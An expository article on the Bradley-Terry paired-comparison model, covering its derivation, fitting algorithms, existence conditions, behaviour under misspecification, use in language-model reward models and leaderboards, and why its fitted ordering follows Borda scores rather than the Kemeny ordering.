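# The Bradley-Terry preference model: the ordering it fits and the disagreement it discards

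## Comparisons, scores and the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons, which are judgments of the form "this one is better than that one". It gives each item a single number, called its score, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that people choose one item over the other. An item can be anything that people compare or that competes in matches, such as a chess player, a wine, a language model, or one of two answers from the same language model. Statisticians usually start from a record of choices and look for the scores that make that record most probable. These scores give one ordering of all the items, which also covers pairs that nobody compared.

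### Why people compare instead of rating

Comparisons avoid a problem with grades, which is that people use grading scales differently. If readers marked each answer out of five, two readers who thought equally well of an answer might give it a three and a four. Averaging the marks would give a score directly, but that score would mix differences between answers with differences between readers. In a comparison, readers only have to say which of two answers is better.

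Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect with the same judges and the same pictures. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, graded 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects such as composition, and also compared them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the grades. Each expert had made far more comparisons than grades (612 against 50 per aspect), but the comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. However, the researchers ranked each expert's comparisons using Elo ratings, a chess rating system closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, which removed any contradictions among that expert's choices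 before they measured agreement.

A smaller study, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also favors comparisons. Eight people judged how well captions fit images, and on average they were faster and agreed more when comparing than when rating. Another reason to use comparisons for language models is that many requests have no single correct answer to check against. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgments, points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

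A drawback of comparisons is that they have no fixed zero. If people prefer A to B, both may be excellent or both dreadful. To place their rankings on a scale from 1 to 5, Zhao and colleagues had to bring back the grades on which the experts agreed.

### Preference probability and log-odds

People differ in which of two items they choose, and the same person may choose differently on another day. The basic quantity is therefore the preference probability of A over B, which is the share of comparisons in the sampled population in which people choose A. For language models, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one answer to another on a given prompt (the user's request).

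Probabilities are awkward to add, because they stop at 0 and 1. Odds and their logarithms behave better. If p is the preference probability, the odds are p/(1−p), so a share of 75% means odds of 3, or three choices for A to every one for B. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at an even split and positive when the first item has the majority, and swapping the two items only changes the sign. The logistic function leads back from log-odds x to a probability:

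$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

| Preference probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 67% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Similar changes in win probability require larger changes in the score difference near 0% and 100%. Raising the probability from 50% to 60% requires an increase of 0.41, while raising it from 90% to 99% requires 2.40.

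### The formula and the product rule

The model is a single equation. Write p with the subscript ij for the preference probability of item i over item j, and s for a score. Then the log-odds that people choose i over j equal the score of i minus the score of j:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = s_i - s_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_{ij} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, which is the missing zero again.

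An older form of the model replaces each score with a positive weight, equal to e raised to the power of the score. The preference probability of i over j is then the weight of i divided by the sum of the two weights. Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. People choose A over B with probability 4/6, or odds of 2, and B over C with probability 2/3, also odds of 2. They choose A over C with probability 4/5, or odds of 4, which is the product of the other two odds. For any weights, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C, because B's weight cancels. The log-odds therefore add, which in this example gives 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386.

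Conversely, if a set of preference probabilities, none of them 0 or 1, obeys the product rule for every three items, there are scores that match all the probabilities. Any one item can be given a score of zero, and every other item its log-odds against that one. By the product rule, the log-odds of every remaining pair then equal the difference between the two scores. So the model is true of a population exactly when people's choices there obey the rule. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit this derivation to a 1955 paper by Good. They also describe a 1983 argument by Jech for using a shared opponent to compare two teams that never met. Jech claimed that it leads to the only correct way of comparing teams' records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument shows why the rule is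 appealing, but not whether people's choices follow it.

Individual votes can form a circle even when the rule holds. One voter picks A over B, the next B over C, and a third C over A. With the weights above, the chance of that is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The chance of the opposite circle (A over C, C over B, B over A) is 4/5 × 1/3 × 1/3, which is also 4/45. Under the model, the two directions are always equally likely, and such circles are only noise. If one direction is more common in a large body of votes, no scores can reproduce that difference.

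### Origins

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players from tournament results. His method chose the scores that make the results most probable, as *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) explains. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who gave the model its name, independently rediscovered it in 1952. A similar model, which grew out of the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of comparative judgment, uses the normal distribution where Bradley and Terry use the logistic function. Hamilton and colleagues write that the two models usually give very similar fits.

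R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, derived the same formula in 1959 from a general principle about choice. Under Luce's choice axiom, the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B doesn't depend on the other options. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, someone choosing among all three picks A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 2/7. Without C, these probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, so A is still twice as likely as B. The Bradley-Terry model is the case with two options.

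### Reward models and the Arena leaderboard

Most reward models are based on this formula. A reward model is a neural network that gives each of a language model's answers a score, called a reward. To train one, a developer has a language model write two answers to each of many prompts and asks an annotator which answer is better. Some annotators also mark how strongly they prefer it, but Lambert reports that developers usually keep only which answer won. In the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, the network has the architecture of a language model and produces one number at the end of the answer. For each pair, the training program subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's and computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the rewards are equal,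 0.13 if the winner's is higher by 2, and 2.13 if the loser's is higher by 2. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all pairs. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward models are most commonly trained with the Bradley-Terry model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward models for chat models in production, which started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its developers also trained a network that reads both answers together and picks the better one, without having to score each one separately.

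Halpern and colleagues call the model correctly specified when the true preference probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form. They also point out that the usual practice assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that when two of them disagree, at least one has made a noisy judgment of a truth they share. That may be close enough for factual questions, but it is a strong assumption for questions of taste or politics.

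The other prominent use is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, excluding any cast after the models' names are revealed. The fit includes some terms besides the scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two such terms in May 2026, including one that accounts for a bias towards the model on the left in a new kind of contest. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, works differently and draws on behaviour such as retries and file downloads.

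Arena reports its scores on the chess scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the main table in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1527 points and that Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place with 1513. Leaving aside ties and the extra terms, a gap of 14 points means that voters would choose the leader over the third-placed model about 52 times in 100. They would choose it over Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, about 56 times in 100. Because these margins are small, even a modest misfit between the model and the votes could affect the order at the top.

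### Transitivity and majority cycles

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. When choices vary from one comparison to the next, transitivity has to be defined in terms of probabilities, and the definition has a weak and a strong version. Suppose the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to C are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the probability of preferring A to C to be at least one half too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities.

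The Bradley-Terry model implies strong stochastic transitivity. If A's score is no lower than B's, and B's is no lower than C's, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. It is therefore at least as wide as either, and a wider gap means a higher probability. The model is also more restrictive than strong stochastic transitivity. If the probabilities of A over B and of B over C are both two thirds, weak stochastic transitivity allows any probability from 50% up for A over C, and strong stochastic transitivity allows any from 67% up, but the Bradley-Terry model allows only 80%. If the true probability is 70%, the order A, B, C agrees with every majority, but no scores match all three probabilities.

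The problem is worse when A wins less than 50% of its comparisons with C. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a majority. This is called a majority cycle, or a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it, and it can occur even when every voter is consistent. No ordering of the three items agrees with all three majorities. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, notes that transitivity is one of the axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which people cite to justify representing a person's preferences with one number. He adds that the preferences developers collect for language models can be intransitive in complex cases.

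Fitting the model to such data still gives every item a score, and the resulting ordering looks like any other. What does that ordering mean when no scores can match the choices they were fitted to, and what happens to the part of the data the scores leave out?

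## How the scores are fitted

Both questions depend on what the fitting procedure maximizes, as a small set of votes shows. Suppose people compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, 100 times. A beats B 60 times, A beats C 60 times and B beats C 88 times. That gives A 120 wins, B 128 and C 52. No scores match these votes exactly. The odds are 1.5 for A over B and 7.33 for B over C, so the product rule requires odds of 11 for A over C. A would then win about 92 of its 100 comparisons with C, but it won only 60.

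### The likelihood and the win totals

The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that the model gives to the whole record of votes. If the votes are independent, it is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. Statisticians work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and peaks at the same scores. With w for the number of times that item i beat item j:

$$\log L(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,\log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

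The Bradley-Terry fit is the set of scores that makes this sum as large as possible. To find it, take the slope of the sum with respect to one item's score. If the model gives item i a probability p of winning a comparison, a win adds 1 − p to the slope and a loss subtracts p. A win that the model already expected therefore pushes the score up only slightly, while an upset pushes it up a lot. Over all of the item's comparisons, with n for the number of comparisons of each pair, the slope is:

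$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial s_i} = \sum_j w_{ij} - \sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

The left-hand sum is the number of comparisons the item won, and the right-hand sum is its expected number of wins given the scores. At the peak the slope is zero for every item, so each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits this result to a 1979 paper by Fienberg.

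With all three scores at zero, the model predicts 100 wins for each answer. A actually won 20 more than that, B won 28 more and C won 48 fewer, so raising the scores of A and B and lowering C's increases the likelihood. With C's score fixed at 0, the likelihood is highest when A's score is about 0.99 and B's is about 1.10.

| Pair | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47.1% |
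| A over C | 60% | 72.9% |
| B over C | 88% | 75.1% |

The predicted wins are 47.1 + 72.9 = 120 for A, 52.9 + 75.1 = 128 for B and 27.1 + 24.9 = 52 for C. All three totals match the votes, although the prediction for each pair is off by about 13 points and B ranks above A.

The votes enter these equations only through the win totals and the number of comparisons of each pair. If A had beaten B 47 times and C 73 times, and B had beaten C 75 times, the totals would be the same and so would the scores. Statisticians call the win totals a sufficient statistic because nothing else in the results affects the estimate. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1963 proof of the converse by Bühlmann and Huber, which shows that if comparisons are independent and the win totals are sufficient, the model must be Bradley-Terry. When three votes form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), reversing all three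 still leaves each item with one win, so the likelihood must stay the same. The two circles are therefore equally probable, which is the product rule again, and so the model is Bradley-Terry. Ranking items by this model therefore means accepting that, for a given schedule of comparisons, the win totals contain all the relevant information.

### Solving the equations

The equations have no general solution in closed form, but Zermelo's 1929 paper already gave a way to solve them by repetition. It uses the positive weights (e to the power of the score), here written as π. An item's expected number of wins is its own weight times a sum over its opponents. Setting this equal to its actual wins, W, and dividing by the sum gives the update rule:

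$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

The steps are:

1. Give every item a weight of 1.
2. For one item, divide its number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two weights, and add up the results.
3. Divide the item's wins by that total to get its new weight.
4. Do the same for all the other items, then rescale the weights so that their product is 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing, and take logarithms to get the scores.

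In the example, the first round gives A a weight of 120/(50 + 50) = 1.2, B 1.28 and C 0.52 before rescaling. Relative to C, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.90. The second round gives 0.98 and 1.07, and the third gives 0.99 and 1.10, both correct to two decimals.

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the procedure works. The log-likelihood is awkward to maximize because it contains logarithms of sums of two weights, which tie the items together. Hunter replaces each logarithm with a straight line that touches it at the current weights. This gives a simpler function that never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current weights. The simpler function can be maximized one item at a time, and its maximum is exactly Zermelo's update. Moving there raises the simpler function, so it must also raise the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is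 concave in the scores, so it has no lower peak where the procedure could get stuck.

The procedure can be slow, though. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, grouped the terms of the same equation differently and obtained another update:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,(1-p_{ij})}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}}$$

Here p is the probability that i beats j under the current weights. The more unexpected a win or loss is, the more it counts, and an item's weight grows if its wins count for more in total than its losses. Both updates lead to the same scores. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's version took 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's took 12. The gap was smaller on most real data. For 9,097 photographs of faces, which people had compared in pairs to judge who was older, Zermelo's took 911 rounds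 and Newman's took 22. For one season of plays between American football teams, they took 49 and 15.

Newman updated the weights one at a time, so that each update used the latest values of the others. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) showed in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's faster rule may never converge if a program updates all the weights at once, particularly when the results depart far from the Bradley-Terry form. Zermelo's rule converges whether the program updates the weights one at a time or all at once.

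The simplest way to handle ties, which the Elo system also uses, is to count each one as half a win for each side. In 1970, Davidson proposed a model that gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the two items are evenly matched.

### When finite scores exist

Only the differences between scores matter, so whoever fits the model has to choose a zero. The example sets C's score to 0. Hunter makes the weights add up to 1, and Newman makes their product 1, so that an item's weight equals its odds of beating an average item.

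The likelihood may have no peak. The condition for a finite solution, which L. R. Ford gave in 1957, is that however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item. The condition fails if nobody compared items across the two groups. The comparison graph (the network that links the items people compared) then falls into separate pieces, and the scores in one piece can all move up or down relative to the other without changing the likelihood. The condition also fails if one group won every comparison with the other, the simplest case being an item that has never lost. The likelihood then keeps rising as the gap between the groups' scores widens, so no finite gap maximizes it.

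Hunter fitted an extension of the model, for rankings of more than two competitors, to the 36 car races of the 2002 NASCAR season. Of the 87 drivers, four had come last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to remove them. Even among the rest, drivers with few results got extreme scores. P. Jones, who finished fourth in a single race, scored 4.15, while M. Martin, who started all 36 and finished twelfth on average, scored 2.08. The standard errors were 1.57 and 1.05, so the gap between the two scores is very uncertain.

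The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a mild preference for moderate scores. In Newman's version, each item receives two fictitious comparisons with an average item, one won and one lost. This is equivalent to assuming, before any votes come in, that an item's probability of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A chain of wins now connects all the items, so a finite solution always exists. With the extra win and loss, an item that has beaten an average opponent ten times out of ten has odds of 11 to 1 and a score of 2.40. After 100 wins out of 100, the odds would be 101 to 1 and the score 4.62. An unbeaten item's score therefore depends on the number of comparisons and the strength of the regularization, since the votes alone set no upper limit. Weakening the regularization can also make the fitting converge arbitrarily slowly, as Vojnovic, Yun and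 Zhou (2020) showed in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*.

### What the fit minimizes when the model is wrong

None of these steps requires the model to be true. When it is false, the procedure still finds the best scores by a definite standard. Suppose people choose one item over another with probability p, and the scores predict q. Over many votes on that pair, the average loss (the negative log-likelihood per vote) splits into two parts:

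$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy H(p) is the loss that would remain even if the prediction q matched the true probability p, because people's choices vary. The rest of the loss is the KL divergence of q from p, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The scores affect only the KL divergence, so maximizing the likelihood minimizes the average KL divergence.

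Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, for preference data of the kind used to train reward models, the scores that minimize the expected loss give the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the comparisons. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability Estimates* gives Hastie and Tibshirani's 1998 version for a finite table of results, in which each pair is weighted by its number of observations.

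If the vote shares in the example are the true probabilities, predicting 50% for every pair gives an average loss of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per vote. The fitted scores give 0.612, and the true shares would give 0.571. The difference between the last two, 0.041 nats, is the average KL divergence, and no other scores can reduce it.

The weights can change the ordering. If people compare A with B 300 times instead of 100 and still choose A 60% of the time, while the other two pairs stay as they were, the fitted scores become 1.14 for A and 0.95 for B. This reverses their order, although nobody's preferences have changed. If a single set of scores could match all the probabilities, the weights would make no difference in the long run, because those scores would have zero divergence on every pair.

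The scores also depend on how closeness is measured. The fit minimizes the divergence between observed and fitted probabilities, whereas least squares would find the score differences nearest to the observed log-odds. In the original example, least squares gives 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B, instead of 0.99 and 1.10. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) warn about this difference in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. If judges record how strongly they prefer one item and all pairs are compared equally often, a researcher can read the fitted scores as the part of the preferences that score differences can express. Equal numbers of comparisons don't guarantee this when judges only choose a winner.

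Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that more data does not remove the error either. They took preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model and altered them so that no scores could match them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. They then trained a small neural network on samples from each version. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting scores in both cases, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 points for the altered ones. With 128 comparisons, the errors were 6.9 and 10.2 points.

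### When the model is exactly right

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the model holds exactly. For a given prompt, suppose that the winning answer comes from one distribution and the losing answer, independently, from another. The preference probabilities then have the Bradley-Terry form, and an answer's score is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

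Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the two probabilities are the chances that y appears as a winner and as a loser. Suppose a developer labels every answer from a strong language model as the winner and every answer from a weak one as the loser. On some prompt, the strong model writes answer X 60% of the time and Y 40%, while the weak model writes X 20% of the time and Y 80%. X is paired as the winner against Y with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and Y against X with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the odds that X beats Y are 6 to 1. The formula gives the same odds, since the ratio is 3 for X and 0.5 for Y, and 3 / 0.5 = 6.

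Conversely, if the preference probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form, some process with independent winners and losers would produce the same probabilities, though the data may have come from a different process. When an annotator chooses between two sampled answers, the winner and the loser generally depend on each other, even if every choice follows the model. Strong dependence doesn't prove that the model is wrong, but Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating it as a sign that the fit needs checking, for example when someone made the winning answer by editing the losing one.

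### When a neural network supplies the scores

A leaderboard and a reward model use the same formula with very different amounts of data for each item. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a study of Chatbot Arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 comparisons per model on average. In reward modelling, an annotator usually sees each answer once, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons. Fitting a separate score to each answer would be useless, because each pair would be disconnected from the others in the comparison graph and the winner within each pair would have an infinite lead.

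A reward model avoids this because its network computes the scores from the text. If θ stands for the network's parameters and each of n comparisons consists of a prompt x, a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_k,y_k^+)-r_\theta(x_k,y_k^-)\big)$$

This is the same negative log-likelihood as before, divided by the number of comparisons. But training now adjusts parameters that all the answers share, so an annotator's choice on one prompt affects the scores of answers to other prompts, including answers that nobody has compared.

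The simplest version, which Springall described in 1973, computes the score as a weighted sum of an item's measured features. At the best fit, the total of each feature over the winning items equals the total the model predicts. If one feature is the length of an answer, the fitted model reproduces the total length of the winning answers, but not necessarily the number of wins for any particular answer. A deep network has no fixed list of features, but each comparison still pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, with a strength equal to the probability the network gave to the loser winning.

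With one pair of answers per prompt, two scores can match any preference probability except 0 or 1, so pairs can conflict only through the parameters that prompts share. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons within prompts give no direct evidence on whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another.

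Sun and colleagues proved that a network of this type can learn the preference probabilities as the number of comparisons grows, provided the true probabilities come from a sufficiently smooth reward function. The guaranteed rate of learning is slower when the numerical representation of the text has more dimensions. Language models use thousands, so the theorem guarantees little for a dataset of ordinary size.

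The fitted scores also depend on which answers the comparisons cover. Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity measure that extends the well-connected comparison graph to neural networks. It is high if two networks that disagree about the test answers must also disagree about the training pairs. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which has many comparisons about safety, ordered 74% of the test pairs correctly. The one trained on SHP reached 78%, although it had learned smaller reward gaps. SHP's connectivity was more than four times that of HH-RLHF. Training on the dataset that supplied the test questions gave 82%. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

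### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. If a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters, so doubling or cubing every reward leaves the choice unchanged. They call a reward model order consistent if it ranks answers as the true reward would. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to aim for this. Sun and colleagues propose an alternative, an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier's log-odds of a win serve as the reward.

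The conference version of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares classifiers with Bradley-Terry models on six language models and two datasets. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of annotators, with errors more likely when two answers were closer in quality. The trained reward models then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt. Classifiers generally picked better answers, and their advantage grew as the labels got noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

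Only the order of the rewards matters for picking the best answer in a batch, but reinforcement learning also uses their sizes. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A language model that gives the worst and best answers equally often gets an average reward of 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would get by always giving the middle answer. If the middle reward rises to 2, the order is unchanged, but always giving the middle answer is now better than the mixture. The sizes also determine how much the penalty for moving away from the original model matters, since doubling every reward halves the penalty's relative weight.

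The argument also assumes that a true order exists. One did in the experiments, because a single reward model had scored all the answers before the simulated errors were added. When human majorities form a cycle, no such order exists, and order consistency gives no reason to choose one ordering over another.

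## Which ordering the fit produces

The Bradley-Terry fit minimizes the total log loss (negative log-likelihood) of the votes. People often describe the result as the ordering that contradicts the votes least, which is true if each vote counts by its log loss. But another ordering can contradict fewer individual choices, as the votes on A, B and C show, even though they contain no majority cycle.

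### Log loss and the count of contradicted choices

A beat B by 60 choices to 40, A beat C by 60 to 40, and B beat C by 88 to 12. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority and contradicts 40 + 40 + 12 = 92 of the 300 choices. No order can contradict fewer, because any order contradicts at least the minority in each pair. But the fitted scores are 1.10 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C, which gives the order B, A, C. This order contradicts the 60 choices of A over B instead of the 40 choices of B over A, so the total rises to 112.

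Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with this structure. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. With ε at 0.4, the preference probabilities are 59.9%, 59.9% and 88.1%, almost the same as the vote shares here. Xing proved that the fit ranks B above A when ε is small and found the same order at ε = 0.4. Xing attributes the uneven odds to people noticing some differences between answers more easily than others.

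The reversal happens because log loss depends on the widths of the gaps between scores. The votes against C would put B 1.99 above C and A 0.41 above C, so B would be 1.59 ahead of A. The direct votes between A and B would put A 0.41 ahead. The direct votes carry more weight than the indirect comparison through C, but the latter implies a gap almost four times as wide, and the compromise leaves B ahead by 0.12.

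Ranking B above A barely lowers the loss. Among scores that keep A at least level with B, the lowest average loss is 0.6131 nats per vote, which occurs when the two are tied. The fitted scores have an average loss of 0.6123, an improvement of only 0.0008, and contradict 20 more choices.

### Why the fit ranks items by Borda score

The order B, A, C matches the order of the win totals, which are 128, 120 and 52, and the match is not a coincidence. In the eighteenth century Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that voters rank the candidates and that each candidate receive one point for every candidate placed below it. A candidate's total is the number of pairwise choices it wins. Dividing that total by the number of comparisons involving the candidate gives its Borda score, the average share of wins against the other candidates. The Borda scores here are 64% for B, 60% for A and 26% for C.

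If people compare every pair equally often, and each item can take any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the items exactly by Borda score. This holds whether or not the model is true. The proof is short and starts from the condition at the peak of the likelihood, where each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Dividing both by the number of comparisons per pair gives, for every item i,

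$$\sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

where p is now the observed share of wins. Next, add one half to both sides, as if each item had also tied with itself. Since σ(0) is one half, the right-hand side becomes a sum over all the items, including i:

$$\tfrac12+\sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}=g(s_i),\qquad g(t)=\sum_{j}\sigma(t-s_j)$$

The function g is the same for every item and increases with t, so ranking items by score gives the same order as ranking them by share of wins. In the example, g is 1.70 at A's score (its win share of 1.20 plus one half) and 1.78 at B's (1.28 plus one half).

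Halpern and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which a developer draws both answers in each comparison from the same distribution. An answer's Borda score is then its probability of beating a random draw, so common opponents count for more. The argument still holds with regularization that treats all items alike, because a penalty that pulls scores towards zero pulls harder on higher scores, so the right-hand side still rises with the score.

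Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the proof to Zermelo's 1929 paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) stated it again. All of them assumed that the preference probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova published something close to this theorem in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell stated it for reward models in 2024, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats their proof without the regularization.

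The ordering affects the language model that a developer trains on the rewards. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by e raised to β times its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here β is the weight on reward relative to the penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model would write B 1.12 times as often as A with β at 1, and about 3.2 times as often with β at 10, even though most people prefer A.

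### Orderings that minimize contradictions

The ordering that contradicts the fewest choices is called the Kemeny ordering, after the mathematician John Kemeny. A related rule, named after Patrick Slater, counts contradicted majorities instead of contradicted choices, so a majority of 51% matters as much as one of 99%. Suppose A beats B in 80% of their comparisons, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 55%. Three orderings contradict only one of these majorities, so they tie under Slater's rule. The Kemeny ordering is A, B, C, because it contradicts only the narrowest majority, C over A.

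The Kemeny problem is equivalent to what computer scientists call the minimum feedback arc set problem. Each pair of items has an arrow from the item the majority chose to the other one, with a weight equal to the winning margin in votes. The problem is to find the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle. If the majorities contain no cycle, there is nothing to remove, and sorting the items by the majorities gives the Kemeny ordering.

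The problem is hard when there are cycles. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, note that the problem is NP-hard with as few as four voters, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. By contrast, Borda scores require only addition, and simple updates can reach the single peak of the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

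Jiang and colleagues also show that Kemeny's and Borda's rules both minimize squared error in predicting people's choices, with each choice coded as +1 or −1 according to which item won. Kemeny's rule can predict only +1 or −1 for a pair, depending on which item it ranks higher. When everyone has judged every pair, Borda's rule predicts the difference between the two items' scores, which can be any number. Its predictions are therefore fitted to the size of each margin, while Kemeny's give only a direction.

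Copeland's rule ranks items by the number of opponents they beat by a majority, ignoring the margins. The table compares all four rules on the example.

| Rule | What moves an item up | Order | Contradicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Majorities over the items below it, weighted by margin | A, B, C | 92 |
| Slater | Majorities over the items below it, whatever their margin | A, B, C | 92 |
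| Copeland | The number of opponents it beats by a majority | A, B, C | 92 |
| Borda, and the fit with equal comparisons | Every choice it wins, including those in contests it loses | B, A, C | 112 |

Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin (2000) that limits how far the Kemeny and Borda orderings can differ. The item that Kemeny's rule ranks first must also rank above Kemeny's last item under Borda's rule, and the same holds with the two rules exchanged. The orderings can otherwise differ in any way. An item that beats every other by a majority, called a Condorcet winner, always comes first under Kemeny's rule. Under Borda's rule, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only to rank above an item that loses to every other.

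The two rules also differ when an item is removed. Without C, only the 60 to 40 vote between A and B remains, so Borda's rule and the Bradley-Terry fit both switch to putting A first. Kemeny's rule keeps A and B in the same order as before. Jiang and colleagues count this kind of consistency among the main advantages of Kemeny's rule.

### When people compare some pairs more often

The Borda theorem requires balance. If some pairs are compared more often than others, each item has its own mixture of opponents, so the function g is no longer the same for every item and the last step of the proof fails.

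In the example, comparing A with B 300 times instead of 100, at the same 60%, put A first. The fit ties the two at 140 comparisons, and A leads B by about 0.33 at 1,000, with scores of 1.22 and 0.89. With still more comparisons, the lead would approach 0.41, the log-odds of a 60% share, because the direct votes would far outweigh the indirect evidence from comparisons with C. With both opponents counted equally, B still wins 64% on average and A 60%, so the fit no longer follows the Borda order at 1,000 comparisons.

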